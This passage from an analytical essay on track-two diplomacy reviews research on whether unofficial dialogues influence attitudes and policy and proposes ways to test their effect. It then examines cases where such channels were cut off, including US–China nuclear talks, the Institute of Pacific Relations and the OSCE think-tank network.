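Kaye identifies three roles for such dialogues. The first is socialisation, in which outside experts teach a small group of influential people arms control concepts and try to correct their mistaken beliefs about neighbouring states. The second is filtering, in which the ideas spread to a wider public through the press, parliaments, schools and civic groups. The third is policy adjustment, in which a government changes a military doctrine or signs an agreement. A dialogue needn't go through these stages in order, and Kaye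 found that filtering was often the weakest stage.

Her Middle Eastern cases include a proposal to make the Gulf a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. A Gulf track-two group promoted the idea, and officials then deliberated on it in the Gulf Cooperation Council, a bloc of Arab monarchies, and in the Arab League. The idea therefore reached officials, but there is little sign that it reached the public. Participants elsewhere in the region were wary of publicity too, because supporting cooperation with Israel could be dangerous for them. Deliberation is also a weak form of policy adjustment, and the Gulf has no such zone today.

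In South Asia, outside experts at track-two workshops proposed a way to monitor whether India and Pakistan were carrying out their confidence-building measures. Indian policymakers who had attended repackaged these proposals as their own initiative, which called for a monitoring organisation. This is good evidence that the participants had absorbed the idea, and it also shows why the transfer of ideas from workshops to policy is so hard to trace. Many people in the region regard confidence-building measures as a foreign import, so an Indian official who wants one adopted has good reason not to credit foreigners.

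Kaye concluded that the South Asian dialogues had been somewhat more effective. She notes that the public there was more receptive to reconciliation, and that the states were culturally similar and recognised each other diplomatically. The state of official talks also mattered. One South Asian group had promoted a pipeline to carry Iranian gas to Pakistan and India, and the idea moved into official talks when the Indian–Pakistani peace process resumed. Arab–Israeli talks had meanwhile stalled. Comparing only two regions that differ in at least four ways cannot show which difference was decisive.

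Kaye's interviews are most revealing about socialisation. Kaye (2005), in *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, an earlier paper on the same two regions, reports several from Tel Aviv and Cairo in January 2001. An Israeli academic told her that meeting Iranians had made him more sensitive to how threatened they felt, and that their fear of an Israeli attack sounded genuine. By contrast, an Israeli official who met a Syrian at an unofficial dialogue became convinced that the gaps between the two countries were unbridgeable, which he hadn't believed before.

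The official's meeting would count as a failure in a study that measured improved attitudes. But if the gaps really were unbridgeable, the meeting gave him accurate information, so it would count as a success under a theory that dialogues work by carrying information. Kaye argues that a dialogue can persuade participants that cooperating with an adversary serves their interests without making them like him any more. Her example is France, which began to cooperate with Germany after the Second World War because it saw an advantage in doing so. The French came to like the Germans only decades later.

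The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody recorded what the participants believed before they went. People remember their past opinions badly, and someone who has spent years attending meetings will not want to conclude that they were pointless. The timing of the interviews may also have affected the answers, since the second intifada had begun only a few months earlier. Kaye has some evidence that doesn't depend on memory and that an outsider could check, such as talks by senior Iranian advisers that closely mirrored the language of the dialogues. However, the advisers might have picked up that language from journals, and people can use the vocabulary of cooperative security without believing in it.

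For a study published in 1998, the psychologist Cynthia Chataway interviewed American officials, the people whom unofficial dialogues are supposed to influence. Such interviews are a useful check on participants' claims, but officials have their own reasons to play down outside help, and they may use track two while disliking it. Their answers are therefore better evidence of how welcome such help is than of how often they use it.

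A researcher can avoid some of these problems by watching the meetings. Christiansen spent ten years among the people who run and attend Pugwash and the Ottawa Dialogue, which is the India–Pakistan series. He describes a private dinner at a London hotel in 2008 where the Israeli ambassador asked an Iranian diplomat to pass the water jug. The Iranian asked if he was sure, because it was heavy water. Heavy water is used in some nuclear reactors, and Iran's production of it was then alarming other governments. Everyone laughed, and the conversation went on.

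The story is good evidence that officials from two states that could not be seen meeting sat at one table and joked about the most dangerous subject between them. It doesn't show that either government acted differently afterwards. Christiansen acknowledges that there is only limited proof that unofficial work has directly affected official efforts to resolve conflicts. He also worked for both organisations, which got him into the room but gave him a stake in them.

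### Following an idea into a negotiation

A stricter method is to start with particular dialogues and look for their ideas in later official talks. Çuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, did this for four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem. These subjects make a useful comparison because water is a fairly technical problem, whereas Jerusalem involves religion and sovereignty.

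Çuhadar distinguished what a dialogue contributed to the process of negotiating from what it contributed to the outcome. A dialogue would contribute to the process if, for example, a negotiator learned from a track-two group how an aquifer works and used that knowledge in talks. Contributing to the outcome is harder, and she observed it only once, when the people trying to transfer the ideas had an effective strategy, the negotiators were open to outside information, and political leaders were willing.

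Organisers control only the first of these conditions, which fits the theory that track two mainly helps officials who already want an agreement. It also suggests that a dialogue will often produce nothing even when organisers run it well, and that poor organisation may waste a rare opportunity.

Çuhadar also identified a barrier that people who study only one side would miss. Transfer was sometimes asymmetrical, with more people or ideas passing from track two to one delegation than to the other. If several Israelis from a water dialogue joined their country's negotiating team while their Palestinian colleagues stayed at their universities, the Israeli team would arrive with a proposal that both groups of experts had helped to write. The Palestinian negotiators would probably still see it as Israeli. Good access on one side of a dialogue between rival states may therefore be of little use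 if the other side's participants have none.

Unlike accounts of famous successes, her study usefully includes attempts that fell short. But it covers only four initiatives in a single conflict, and only one fully succeeded, so it's impossible to know whether all three conditions were necessary. Anything else unusual about that occasion might also have mattered.

Lieberfeld (2002) reached a more favourable verdict in *Evaluating the Contributions of Track-Two Diplomacy to Conflict Termination in South Africa*, which compared three initiatives that brought white South Africans together with the African National Congress (ANC) before official negotiations began. He found that the meetings contributed directly to official decisions about whether and how to negotiate. He also found indirect effects through public opinion and party politics, which are roughly what Kaye means by filtering and which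 she rarely found in the Middle East.

South Africa differs from a rivalry between great powers in ways that probably helped. Both sides expected to keep living in the same country, and the government had much to learn about the ANC because it had refused to deal with it openly. The conflict also ended in a settlement, so anyone looking for its origins was likely to find some. A similar study of a conflict that dragged on might find equally well-informed memos but no sign that anyone acted on them.

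More recent research has concentrated on civil wars. For *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, Paffenholz (2023) interviewed people about the wars in Yemen and Syria, and examined both effective instances of transfer and the obstacles to it. The study includes a framework that organisers can use to plan transfer as well as assess it. Including planning is sensible, since Çuhadar and Dayton found little of it among Israeli–Palestinian organisers. Like Kaye's work, the study relies on accounts from people involved in a secretive activity. In *Transfer 2.0*, Çuhadar and Paffenholz (2020) had argued that researchers should look for transfer from other kinds of participation in peace talks as well as from track-two workshops. This would give researchers more cases to compare.

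### Official and unofficial mediators compared

Tracing works for a handful of cases, but Böhmelt (2010), in *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, used statistics on a large number of conflicts. He described his study as the first of its kind on the tracks of diplomacy. He compared the effectiveness of interventions by official mediators, such as states and international organisations, by unofficial ones, such as private individuals and non-governmental organisations, and by both together.

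Böhmelt found that official mediation tended to be the most effective track. He attributed this to states' greater resources and leverage, which let them offer rewards or threaten penalties. He also found that combining official and unofficial efforts could be more effective than either alone. Advocates of track two have some reason to welcome the second result, since few of them claim that unofficial talks can replace diplomacy.

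Nobody assigns mediators to conflicts at random. *Dispute or Mediator* (Pospieszna and Schneider, 2014) describes two explanations for why some mediators succeed more often than others. One is the mediator's skill, power and strategy, and the other is the nature of the conflict. If certain mediators tend to get certain conflicts, the two explanations are hard to separate.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose official and unofficial mediators are equally good, each settling 60% of easy disputes and 20% of hard ones. Each kind handles 100 disputes, but one gets 80 easy disputes and 20 hard ones, while the other gets the reverse. The table gives the number each would settle.

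| Who gets most of the easy disputes | Official mediators settle | Unofficial mediators settle |
|---|---|---|
| Official mediators | 52 | 28 |
| Unofficial mediators | 28 | 52 |
| Neither (50 easy and 50 hard each) | 40 | 40 |

In the first row, official mediators appear almost twice as effective although they are no better at the job.

Bias in real data could make unofficial mediation look either worse or better than it is. Unofficial mediators often take on hard cases, in which governments refuse to talk to each other or to a rebel movement. A government that cares about its reputation may also prefer to mediate disputes it expects to settle. Both tendencies would make unofficial efforts look worse. But private mediators can't work without an invitation, so they may end up with the parties who are readiest to talk, while great powers get drawn into the worst wars because they can't ignore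 them. That would make unofficial efforts look better.

The result for combined efforts may overstate the benefit of combining the tracks. Institutes and foundations are attracted to negotiations that are going well, and officials are more willing to work with outsiders once an agreement is in sight. A combined effort may therefore be partly a sign that the parties were about to settle anyway.

Böhmelt used a Heckman selection model to address this problem. The model first estimates which conflicts are likely to attract mediation, then uses that estimate to adjust the comparison of results, allowing for unmeasured factors that affect both whether mediation happens and how it turns out. This helps correct for differences between mediated and unmediated conflicts, but it doesn't automatically correct for how the track was chosen in the mediated ones. Selection models also work best when the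 researcher can find something that affects whether mediation happens but not whether it succeeds, which is difficult in international politics.

Even if Böhmelt's estimates are right, they apply only loosely to most dialogues between rival states. He studied third parties who intervene in a conflict. The Pacific Forum's nuclear dialogue had no third party, since an American and a Chinese institute ran it together, and it wasn't meant to settle anything within a year or two. If a dialogue made a future crisis slightly less dangerous, that effect would not show up in a dataset of mediation outcomes.

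### Experiments on contact

Experiments deal with selection directly by using a lottery to decide who attends a meeting. Attendees and non-attendees should be alike on average beforehand, so later differences are probably due to the meeting. Researchers can't easily assign access to foreign ministers by lottery, but they can assign ordinary people to meetings that way.

One of the studies closest to a track-two workshop comes from Sri Lanka during its ethnic conflict. *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) compared participants in an intensive four-day workshop for members of different ethnic groups with two control groups. A year later, the participants still showed more empathy towards the other ethnicity. They also gave more money to help poor children from that ethnicity, which is more convincing than questionnaire answers because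 donating costs them money.

That a four-day event still had an effect a year later counts against the view that people forget what they learned once they go home. But the comparison is reliable only if the control groups resembled the participants, and people willing to spend four days with members of the other community may already have been more generous towards them. Using two control groups reduces this problem but does not remove it, as choosing participants by lottery would have. The donations also do not show whether participants changed their minds about the issues over which the war was being fought, such as how much autonomy Tamil areas should have.

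The Sri Lankan study belongs to a very large literature on the contact hypothesis, the idea that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice against it. The standard reference is *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (2006), in which Pettigrew and Tropp pooled 713 samples from 515 studies. They found that contact typically reduces prejudice, that the effect usually extends beyond the people one has met to the whole group, and that more rigorous studies show larger effects.

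However, most of those studies were not experiments. In *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, Paluck, Green and Green (2019) looked for studies that assigned people to contact at random and measured the result at least a day later. They reviewed hundreds of studies and found 27, nearly two-thirds of which had appeared since the earlier review. Strikingly few studies met even the modest requirement of a day's delay.

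The 27 experiments still support the conclusion that contact typically reduces prejudice. But Paluck and colleagues report that only 11 concerned contact across racial or ethnic lines, and that programmes aimed at ethnic or racial prejudice had substantially weaker effects than others. They found no experiments on racial or ethnic prejudice among adults beyond student age. Researchers had also not systematically tested the conditions under which contact is supposed to work best, which the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954. A post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *The other side of the night* (2017), praised an early version of the review for stating these gaps as openly as its conclusions.

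Organisers of dialogues try to match the ranks of participants across the table and give them a common task, practices that resemble conditions Allport thought important. These practices may be sound, but experiments have not yet shown how much of the effect of contact would disappear without them.

Other evidence suggests that the effects last for at least a while. *Can we really reduce ethnic prejudice outside the lab*, a meta-analysis of real-world contact programmes, pooled 123 comparisons with 11,371 participants soon after the programmes ended and found better attitudes towards other ethnic groups. The improvement persisted after a month or more, but only 25 comparisons with 1,650 participants measured this, so the evidence for persistence is much more limited than the evidence for an initial effect.

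That analysis also found that indirect contact worked, such as contact over the internet or learning that someone in one's own group has a friend in the other. This bears on Kaye's weak link, because if people can become less hostile by hearing about a colleague's experience, a dialogue might affect many more people than attend it. But the colleague has to talk about it, and participants in the Middle East often had good reason not to.

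Published averages may overstate how much contact reduces prejudice. Lowe (2025), in *Has intergroup contact delivered*, notes that field experiments tend to find a reduction, but that the evidence as a whole shows signs of p-hacking and a file-drawer problem. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The file-drawer problem is that studies which find nothing tend to remain unpublished. Both make an effect look larger than it is. Lowe's remedy is to pool only experiments whose plans were registered in advance, and a boom in such work over the past five to ten years has produced enough of them to do so.

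### Why students may differ from policy elites

The people in these experiments are mostly young, and many are meeting members of the other group properly for the first time. A retired ambassador who has negotiated with Chinese officials for 30 years has already had that contact. Another two days of it may teach her something about a new missile, but she probably already sees Chinese people as human.

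A participant may also have no prejudice to lose. If an American general worries about Chinese missiles because of what they can hit, a more favourable view of Chinese people won't reduce that threat. This was part of Christian Ruhl's objection to relying on contact research, and the experiments don't resolve it. They would address it better if they measured the outcomes Kaye cares about, such as whether participants think cooperation would serve their own side's interests, or whether they can predict the other side's reactions more accurately.

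Officials and former officials also answer to other people. A participant in the Sri Lankan workshop who felt more empathy could express it by making a donation without anyone's permission, but a serving diplomat who comes home with a softer view has to persuade a minister and a cabinet, and faces the re-entry problem at each step. Questionnaires are also less informative when the respondents are professionals, because they may give the answers their government would want a foreign researcher to hear.

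Dialogue may affect elites more than it affects students. A standing programme gives its participants far more contact than a four-day workshop does. Specialists have professional reasons to remember what they learn, and a small change in one well-placed person may matter more than a large change in a thousand students. Nobody has enough evidence to say whether effects on elites are larger or smaller, so treating them as the same is an assumption.

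Experiments on people in government are at least possible. In *Altruism in governance*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen describe a preregistered randomised trial with Pakistani deputy ministers. They tested two kinds of training meant to make officials more altruistic. One emphasised the usefulness of empathy, and the other the idea that people can change their own character.

In *Training effective altruism*, Mehmood and colleagues report that the ministers' behaviour changed as well as their answers. They cooperated more in strategic games, and four months after the training they were visiting orphanages and volunteering in poor schools more often. They also gave more blood, but only when a blood bank told them it needed their exact blood type. The researchers take this to mean that the ministers were considering whether their donation would do any good, not just wishing to appear generous.

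This trial is evidence against the objection that senior people are too busy or too guarded to take part in an experiment. But the ministers were all on one side, and the trial didn't require them to trust a rival state. Being considerate towards an adversary can end a career, unlike being kind to orphans, which is popular. A comparable trial for track two would have to bring together people from rival states, such as India and Pakistan, and then observe how they behaved back in their own capitals.

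The evidence for changes in attitude is much stronger than the evidence for changes in policy. The research on attitudes includes randomised experiments, some with delayed measurements and some that measured real behaviour, though the effect is weaker for ethnic prejudice and untested among the kind of people who attend security dialogues. The research on policy consists of interviews, a few careful tracings such as Çuhadar's, and one large statistical comparison of mediators. The results of that comparison depend on how well it handles selection. The tracings show that transfer to policy does happen, but not how often it happens in dialogues that nobody chose to study.

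### A test that organisers could run

Institutes could close part of this gap themselves, fairly cheaply, by writing things down before they know how they will turn out. Much of the trouble in attributing the ABM Treaty or the Indian–Pakistani measures comes from people looking back from a success. A register of proposals would let them look forward. It could work like this:

1. Before a dialogue, a researcher asks officials in each relevant ministry which ideas on the subject they have already considered.
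2. Immediately afterwards, the hosts list every specific proposal that participants discussed, in enough detail that a stranger could recognise it later. They deposit the list under seal with an archive that both sides trust.
3. The researcher also lists comparable proposals from journals and other institutes that the dialogue did not discuss.
4. After two, five and ten years, readers who don't know which list a proposal came from search official texts for each one and judge whether a government used it.
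5. The researcher interviews officials about the apparent matches and publishes the totals, including the failures.

The first step matters because the dialogue can't be credited with an idea that officials already had, except perhaps for giving them a safe way to test it. The second gives a denominator, which historians of Pugwash have never had. The fourth step needs blind readers because someone who wants to find a match for a vague proposal can find one in almost any official text. Organisers would have an incentive to list dozens of obvious ideas in the hope that some would be adopted. The comparison list would expose this, since obvious ideas from elsewhere would be adopted just as often.

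A bolder version would choose topics by lottery, since organisers usually have more topics than time. If they drew up 40 proposals they considered equally promising and chose 20 at random for discussion, the other 20 would make a very good comparison group.

Governments adopt few proposals of any kind, which makes the effect of a dialogue hard to detect. Suppose they would adopt 10% of proposals without a dialogue and 25% with one, an impressive effect. With 20 proposals in each group, they would on average adopt two of the undiscussed proposals and five of the discussed ones. If the dialogue had made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. A researcher would need about 100 proposals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. If each memorandum counted as one proposal, CSCAP would take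 more than 200 years to write that many at its early pace.

So one dialogue can't test itself in this way, but a funder that supports several could require them all to use the same register and pool the results. Researchers could also measure outcomes that are more common than adoption, such as whether an official has heard of a proposal a year later or has asked for a briefing on it. These are weaker evidence of influence, but if officials have never heard of most of the proposals, later steps such as adoption can't have happened, and organisers would learn this within a year.

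Information about intentions calls for a different test, because a government can learn something valuable without adopting anything. Before and after a meeting, participants could estimate the probability of events that will be settled within a year, such as whether the other side will agree to official talks on a given subject. Specialists who had applied but lost a lottery for places would make the same forecasts at the same times. If the participants' second forecasts were more accurate than the other group's, rather than merely more optimistic, the dialogue had taught them something true.

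This would also catch disinformation at least some of the time, since people who believe a false reassurance should make worse forecasts. It requires no access to ministries or change in policy, and participants could answer anonymously. Its main limitation is that the most important events, such as an attack, are too rare to appear on a one-year list of questions.

The need for secrecy would be the strongest objection to either test. Participants may speak less freely if they know someone is cataloguing their ideas, even without names, and a Chinese or Iranian host might refuse outright. A sealed archive reduces that risk, and a register could leave out anything a participant asked to withdraw. The hosts would have to record the number of withdrawn proposals, since those might be the most important.

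## What happened when contact was cut off

Nobody has yet run an experiment on dialogue between rival states, but when governments break off contact, observers can see which channels stay open and what the governments lose when one closes. This is only a rough substitute for an experiment, because governments usually cut contact when relations are already bad, and whatever goes wrong afterwards may have little to do with the missing talks.

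### The military talks of 2022–23

China suspended military communication with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two sides didn't resume their regular talks on dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft until April 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-China military talks on air and maritime safety resume* (2024).

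Unofficial contact continued, but there was less of it. A month before Pelosi's visit, The Star's *Unofficial US-China dialogue* (2022) reported that such exchanges had declined as relations worsened and Covid-19 reduced face-to-face meetings. Sarah Beran and her colleagues used the remaining dialogues to explore the level at which military talks might resume and the topics they might cover. At their November 2023 summit in California, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore the talks.

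Other accounts credit officials. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026), which draws on interviews with 33 former members of the administration, emphasises the "strategic channel" between Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, which helped prepare the summit. CSIS's *Don't Blink* also credits the two men's private meetings in Vienna and Malta. *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (Kuramitsu, 2024) attributes the resumption to the leaders' decision and doesn't mention unofficial talks.

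These accounts are compatible with Beran's, because she claims only that the soundings helped work out what renewed talks might look like. The soundings couldn't remove the main obstacle. According to Trivium China (2023), a research firm, Beijing insisted that Washington first lift its sanctions on Li Shangfu, the Chinese defence minister. News that Li was under investigation for corruption emerged the day before Sullivan and Wang met in Malta in September 2023. China dismissed him in late October, and within days Fortune's *China and U.S. appear to restart military talks* (2023) reported signs of a resumption. The approaching summit may have mattered as much as Li's dismissal.

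Contact resumed with a video call between the two countries' top generals on 21 December. On 8 and 9 January 2024, a Chinese major general and an American deputy assistant secretary led talks at the Pentagon, the first formal in-person meeting between the two militaries in four years. The soundings had covered the rank of participants and the subjects for discussion, so they may have shaped these arrangements. But nobody has published the ideas that Beran's colleagues suggested, so outsiders can't compare them with the result. The most likely interpretation is that unofficial talks saved officials some time once their leaders wanted an agreement, as the drafting theory would predict.

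Unofficial talks achieved much less where leaders didn't want an agreement. The Quincy Institute's *How to Break the Impasse in U.S.-China Crisis Communication* (2023) describes years of detailed unofficial dialogues and simulations on how to control a crisis, but the official arrangements still consisted mainly of communication links and non-binding guidelines for incidents at sea or in the air. Michael Swaine, a crisis-management specialist cited in *Don't Blink*, similarly says that experts have agreed on many crisis mechanisms in track-two talks, but the two governments have put few of them into practice.

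### A nuclear dialogue with one sponsor

The best-documented case of an unofficial channel closing is the China-US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, which the Pacific Forum took over from CSIS after the first couple of years. Roberts, a former Pentagon official who attended most of the meetings, says it met 22 times in 15 years. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on the dialogue, or roughly $230,000 a meeting. Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, wanted each side to "demystify" itself to the other.

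Santoro and Gromoll (2020) recall in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* that Chinese delegates at first arrived with prepared talking points. The delegates disliked the word "deterrence", which to them suggested blackmail, and looked alarmed when an American spoke of strengthening it. Participants took four or five years to agree on such basic concepts, and three to five years to trust one another enough to speak frankly outside the sessions. At DTRA's average rate of spending, building that trust cost between $1 million and $1.7 million. A two-year grant would have ended before participants reached either point.

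The later meetings were much more informative. Chinese delegates began to disagree with one another in front of the Americans. Officers from China's nuclear missile force, who hadn't attended the first rounds, at first sat along the back wall, then moved to the table and presented papers. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who wrote a chapter for Roberts's volume, remembers Hu Side, China's top nuclear scientist, giving a substantial briefing on the modernisation of the country's arsenal.

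For years the dialogue was also more durable than official contact. In April 2008 the two defence ministries held a seminar on nuclear issues at the Pentagon. China postponed the next session that year over an American arms sale to Taiwan, and the ministries never held it. The unofficial series continued and grew from 29 participants at its first Beijing meeting to more than 80.

Both governments made limited use of what their experts learned. Roberts says the dialogue helped new officials learn the subject, corrected misperceptions and let the Americans test reactions to a few proposals, but he concludes that American policy didn't adapt to what his side learned. For example, American officials assured Beijing that their missile defences were too limited to stop a large Chinese attack. Chinese experts repeatedly explained to well-connected Americans why this didn't reassure them. China planned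 only to retaliate with the few missiles that survived an American first strike, and even limited defences might stop those. The American government kept giving the same assurance anyway.

Chinese experts apparently agreed unanimously that Beijing should accept an American invitation to official nuclear talks, but the Communist Party rejected their advice. The dialogue had senior participants on both sides, so it is hard to blame these failures on poor access. Santoro, who helped organise the dialogue and now heads the Pacific Forum, has since written that its real impact is almost certainly impossible to determine.

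### Why DTRA stopped paying

DTRA ended its support in 2019, and Yao dates the formal termination to March 2020. Roberts gives several reasons for the American decision. The meetings were producing fewer new insights, fewer senior Chinese officers were attending, and the Chinese hosts were struggling to get permission to meet in Beijing. DTRA also wanted to spend the money on dialogues among American allies and partners. Above all, China still refused official talks. Washington had warned that it wouldn't accept unofficial talks as a permanent substitute, and officials felt they had to follow through.

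Yao gives more weight to American actions. China postponed the 2018 Beijing round of the unofficial nuclear talks because of new American sanctions on the Chinese army's equipment department and its head at the time, Li Shangfu. The same sanctions obstructed the official military talks in 2023. Chinese participants also found it harder to get American visas, and Yao reports that several were harassed at American airports.

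These accounts are compatible. The Chinese side had let the dialogue weaken before the American side closed it. But Washington could use the dialogue as a bargaining chip only because one government agency paid for nearly all of it. At a workshop Roberts convened in September 2020, Chinese experts worried that an unrealistic American wish for official talks had got in the way of something useful.

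The closure didn't quickly produce official talks either. Kuramitsu (2023), in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*, reports that the two governments met on nuclear arms control on 6 November 2023, for the first time in nearly five years. Mallory Stewart, who led the American delegation, later said that there hadn't been much substantive progress. In July 2024 China suspended the talks, again over arms sales to Taiwan. The Pacific Forum's series had been closed for four years by the time of the November meeting, which counts against the view that unofficial dialogue must prepare the way for official talks. The meeting also counts against the view that such preparation is unnecessary, because the officials achieved very little without it.

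### What the gap cost

If dialogues mainly carry information, closing this one should have left the United States less informed. In June 2021, during the gap, the American press reported that China was building more than 100 missile silos in its western desert. China now has about 600 nuclear warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030, according to estimates cited by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026). Satellites could show the silos but not why China's leaders wanted them, and the dialogue was meant to answer that sort of question.

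However, the Chinese experts might not have known. They had spent years explaining why China needed only a small force, and Roberts was already asking in 2020 whether the leadership still followed that reasoning. If it didn't, further meetings might have left the Americans confident in an outdated explanation.

The dialogue's personal relationships outlasted its funding. Roberts's online workshop in 2020 brought together about a dozen experts from each country. USIP's *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2021) opened with paired essays by Roberts and Li Bin, a nuclear specialist at Tsinghua University. The US National Academies also kept up a separate dialogue with Chinese scientists that had begun in 1988. The Chinese–English glossary of nuclear terms that the two groups published in 2008 remained useful to anyone who resumed talks.

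The Pacific Forum's series restarted in Shanghai in March 2024, as Dawn's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024) reported. Santoro described "frustrations" on both sides in MTV Lebanon's *U.S. and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years*, but said both delegations saw reason to continue. The State Department held that such meetings couldn't replace formal talks, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms informal nuclear talks with China* (2024). Washington had taken the same view when it closed the earlier series, but this time the view didn't stop the meetings because Washington wasn't the sponsor.

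### When an institute's own government turns on it

The Institute of Pacific Relations had much in common with CSCAP. Founded in Honolulu in 1925, it linked national councils around the Pacific, held regular conferences and published the journal *Pacific Affairs*. American foundations and companies paid much of the cost. The institute could survive serious disputes between its members' governments. Japanese delegates attended its 1931 conference in China, held about a month after Japanese troops seized the Chinese city of Mukden.

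Domestic politics in the United States led to the closure of the Institute of Pacific Relations. After the Communist victory in China in 1949, Senator Joseph McCarthy and others accused people connected with the institute of having helped to "lose" China. A Senate subcommittee seized the institute's files, held hearings in 1951 and 1952, and concluded that Communists had used it to influence American policy. Donors withdrew, and the tax authorities revoked the American organisation's tax exemption in 1955. The organisation won the exemption back in court but closed in 1960. Its journal, *Pacific Affairs*, moved to the University of British Columbia, which still publishes it.

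The institute had been valuable partly because of its contacts with Communists and with American officials, but its accusers treated those contacts as evidence of subversion. Exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories ended over similar suspicions in 1998, after a congressional inquiry alleged that China had stolen technology.

More recently, the United States government moved against two institutes that Congress had created. One of them, the US Institute of Peace (USIP), had run dialogues with China, and once took Pentagon and State Department officials to Beijing for the fifth round of a track 1.5 project on avoiding crises. In February 2025 President Trump ordered USIP to shrink to the minimum required by law. His administration removed most of its board, took over its headquarters with police help and dismissed nearly all its staff. A federal judge ruled in May that the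 takeover was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended her ruling in June while the case continued. In December the State Department added Trump's name to the institute's.

A similar order in March 2025 cut back the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute with well-known programmes on China and Russia. Its director resigned and most of its staff went on leave within weeks. At the end of 2025, neither institute had the staff to do what it had done a year earlier. The Wilson Center had private as well as public funding, but the private money gave it little protection from a government with power over its charter, appointments and building.

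### Danger to the people who take part

In December 2018 Chinese authorities detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian diplomat on leave who was working for the International Crisis Group, a non-governmental organisation that studies conflicts. Nine days earlier Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States. China charged Kovrig with spying and held him until September 2021, when it freed him within hours of Meng's release.

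The timing strongly suggests that China was holding Kovrig to pressure Canada. But his work also made him easy to accuse of spying. An analyst who asks officials and scholars about policy, then writes up the answers for foreign readers, openly does much of what an intelligence officer does in secret. In January 2019 more than 100 scholars and former diplomats warned in an open letter that his arrest would make people like them more reluctant to travel to China.

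Unofficial contact continued. Pugwash held its Shanghai meeting on arms control in December 2019, while Kovrig was in detention, and some participants thought relations between China and the United States were at their lowest point in almost 50 years. An invitation from a well-connected Chinese host probably offers some safety that an analyst working alone lacks. If so, fear makes visitors more dependent on hosts close to the state, who are least likely to depart from its official positions.

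Russia has used the law more systematically. Since 2015 its prosecutors have been able to declare a foreign organisation "undesirable", which bans its work in the country and exposes Russians who take part to fines and eventually prison. In April 2022, soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the justice ministry revoked the registrations of several foreign organisations, including the Carnegie Moscow Center, the Russian branch of an American think tank. Carnegie opened a centre in Berlin the following year and hired some of the same experts, who could still analyse Russia but could no longer invite Russian officials to informal meetings.

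Some unofficial contact with Moscow continued even then. The Moscow Times (2023) published a former American official's account of track 1.5 talks during the war. He said the Americans had emphasised that the United States needed a Russia "strong enough" to create stability along its borders. This is one person's account, but if it is accurate, it shows how easily a private view could mislead, since Russian listeners might well have taken the remark for a signal from the White House.

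Santoro finds the Russian case discouraging because American and Russian arms control experts had known one another for decades, yet their ties neither prevented nor limited the collapse in relations. This counts against any claim that a community of experts can restrain a leader who has decided on war. It matters less for the claim that they can help later, when the two governments want to talk again.

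### The OSCE Network after the invasion

The OSCE Network of Think Tanks and Academic Institutions was a young standing network when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Institutes had created it with encouragement from the secretary general of the OSCE, the European security organisation that grew out of the Helsinki Final Act. Andrei Zagorski of IMEMO, a leading Russian institute, was among the moderators at its launch in June 2013, according to Maynooth University's *OSCE Network of Think Tanks and Academic Institutions*.

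Before the war, the network dealt directly with relations between Russia and NATO. *OSCE Network of Think Tanks and Academic Institutions*, a page from IFSH, the Hamburg institute that coordinated the network, lists a report on arms control in the areas where Russian and NATO forces face each other. Members published it in English and Russian and presented it in Brussels and Moscow in October 2019.

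After the invasion the network kept working, but its work changed. *Russia's War Against Ukraine* (Friesendorf and Wolff 2022) collected 20 short papers by members on whether the OSCE could survive. Zagorski did not contribute. Some contributors wanted to reduce the OSCE to a series of conferences, partly so that Russia could still take part. Contributor Philip Remler thought that talks with Russia could be productive if they left out the two sides' incompatible maximum demands. According to IFSH, members debated the war in an online event in July 2022, with support from the Austrian government.

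These activities suggest that the network had become mainly a place to discuss Russia, when it had once also been a way to reach Russians. By the end of 2023, it had around 150 member institutions in more than 40 countries and money from the German foreign ministry and other governments. The institute in Hamburg stopped coordinating it then and now describes it in the past tense. The network's large membership didn't keep the channel to Moscow open, because few people on the Russian side could safely use it.

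### Comparing the interruptions

| Case | Funding | Legal safety | Access to government | Continuity of people | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China contacts, 2022–23 | Several institutes | Lawful, but travel was hard | White House officials used them | Unclear | The dialogues, and later the military talks |
| US–China nuclear dialogue | Almost all from DTRA | Visa and airport problems | Strong until 2018 | Strong until 2018 | Personal ties and, after five years, a new series |
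| Institute of Pacific Relations | Foundations and companies | Senate investigation | Damaged by the accusations | Broken | Its journal, in Canada |
| Carnegie Moscow Center | An American think tank | Closed by Russia | Lost in Moscow | Partial | Research from Berlin |
| OSCE Network | Germany and other states | Risky for Russians | Kept with the OSCE, doubtful with Russia | Partial | Publications, until at least 2022 |
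| US Institute of Peace | Mostly Congress | Taken over by its own government | Strong, then lost | Most staff dismissed | Earlier publications |

One agency could close the nuclear dialogue because it paid for nearly everything. CSCAP was safer in this respect because each national committee raised its own money. But several funders don't help much when the same threat frightens all of them. The Institute of Pacific Relations had many donors, and an accusation of disloyalty drove them all away. Having money, staff or a host in a second country seems to protect an institute better from its own government, as it did for *Pacific Affairs* and Carnegie's experts.

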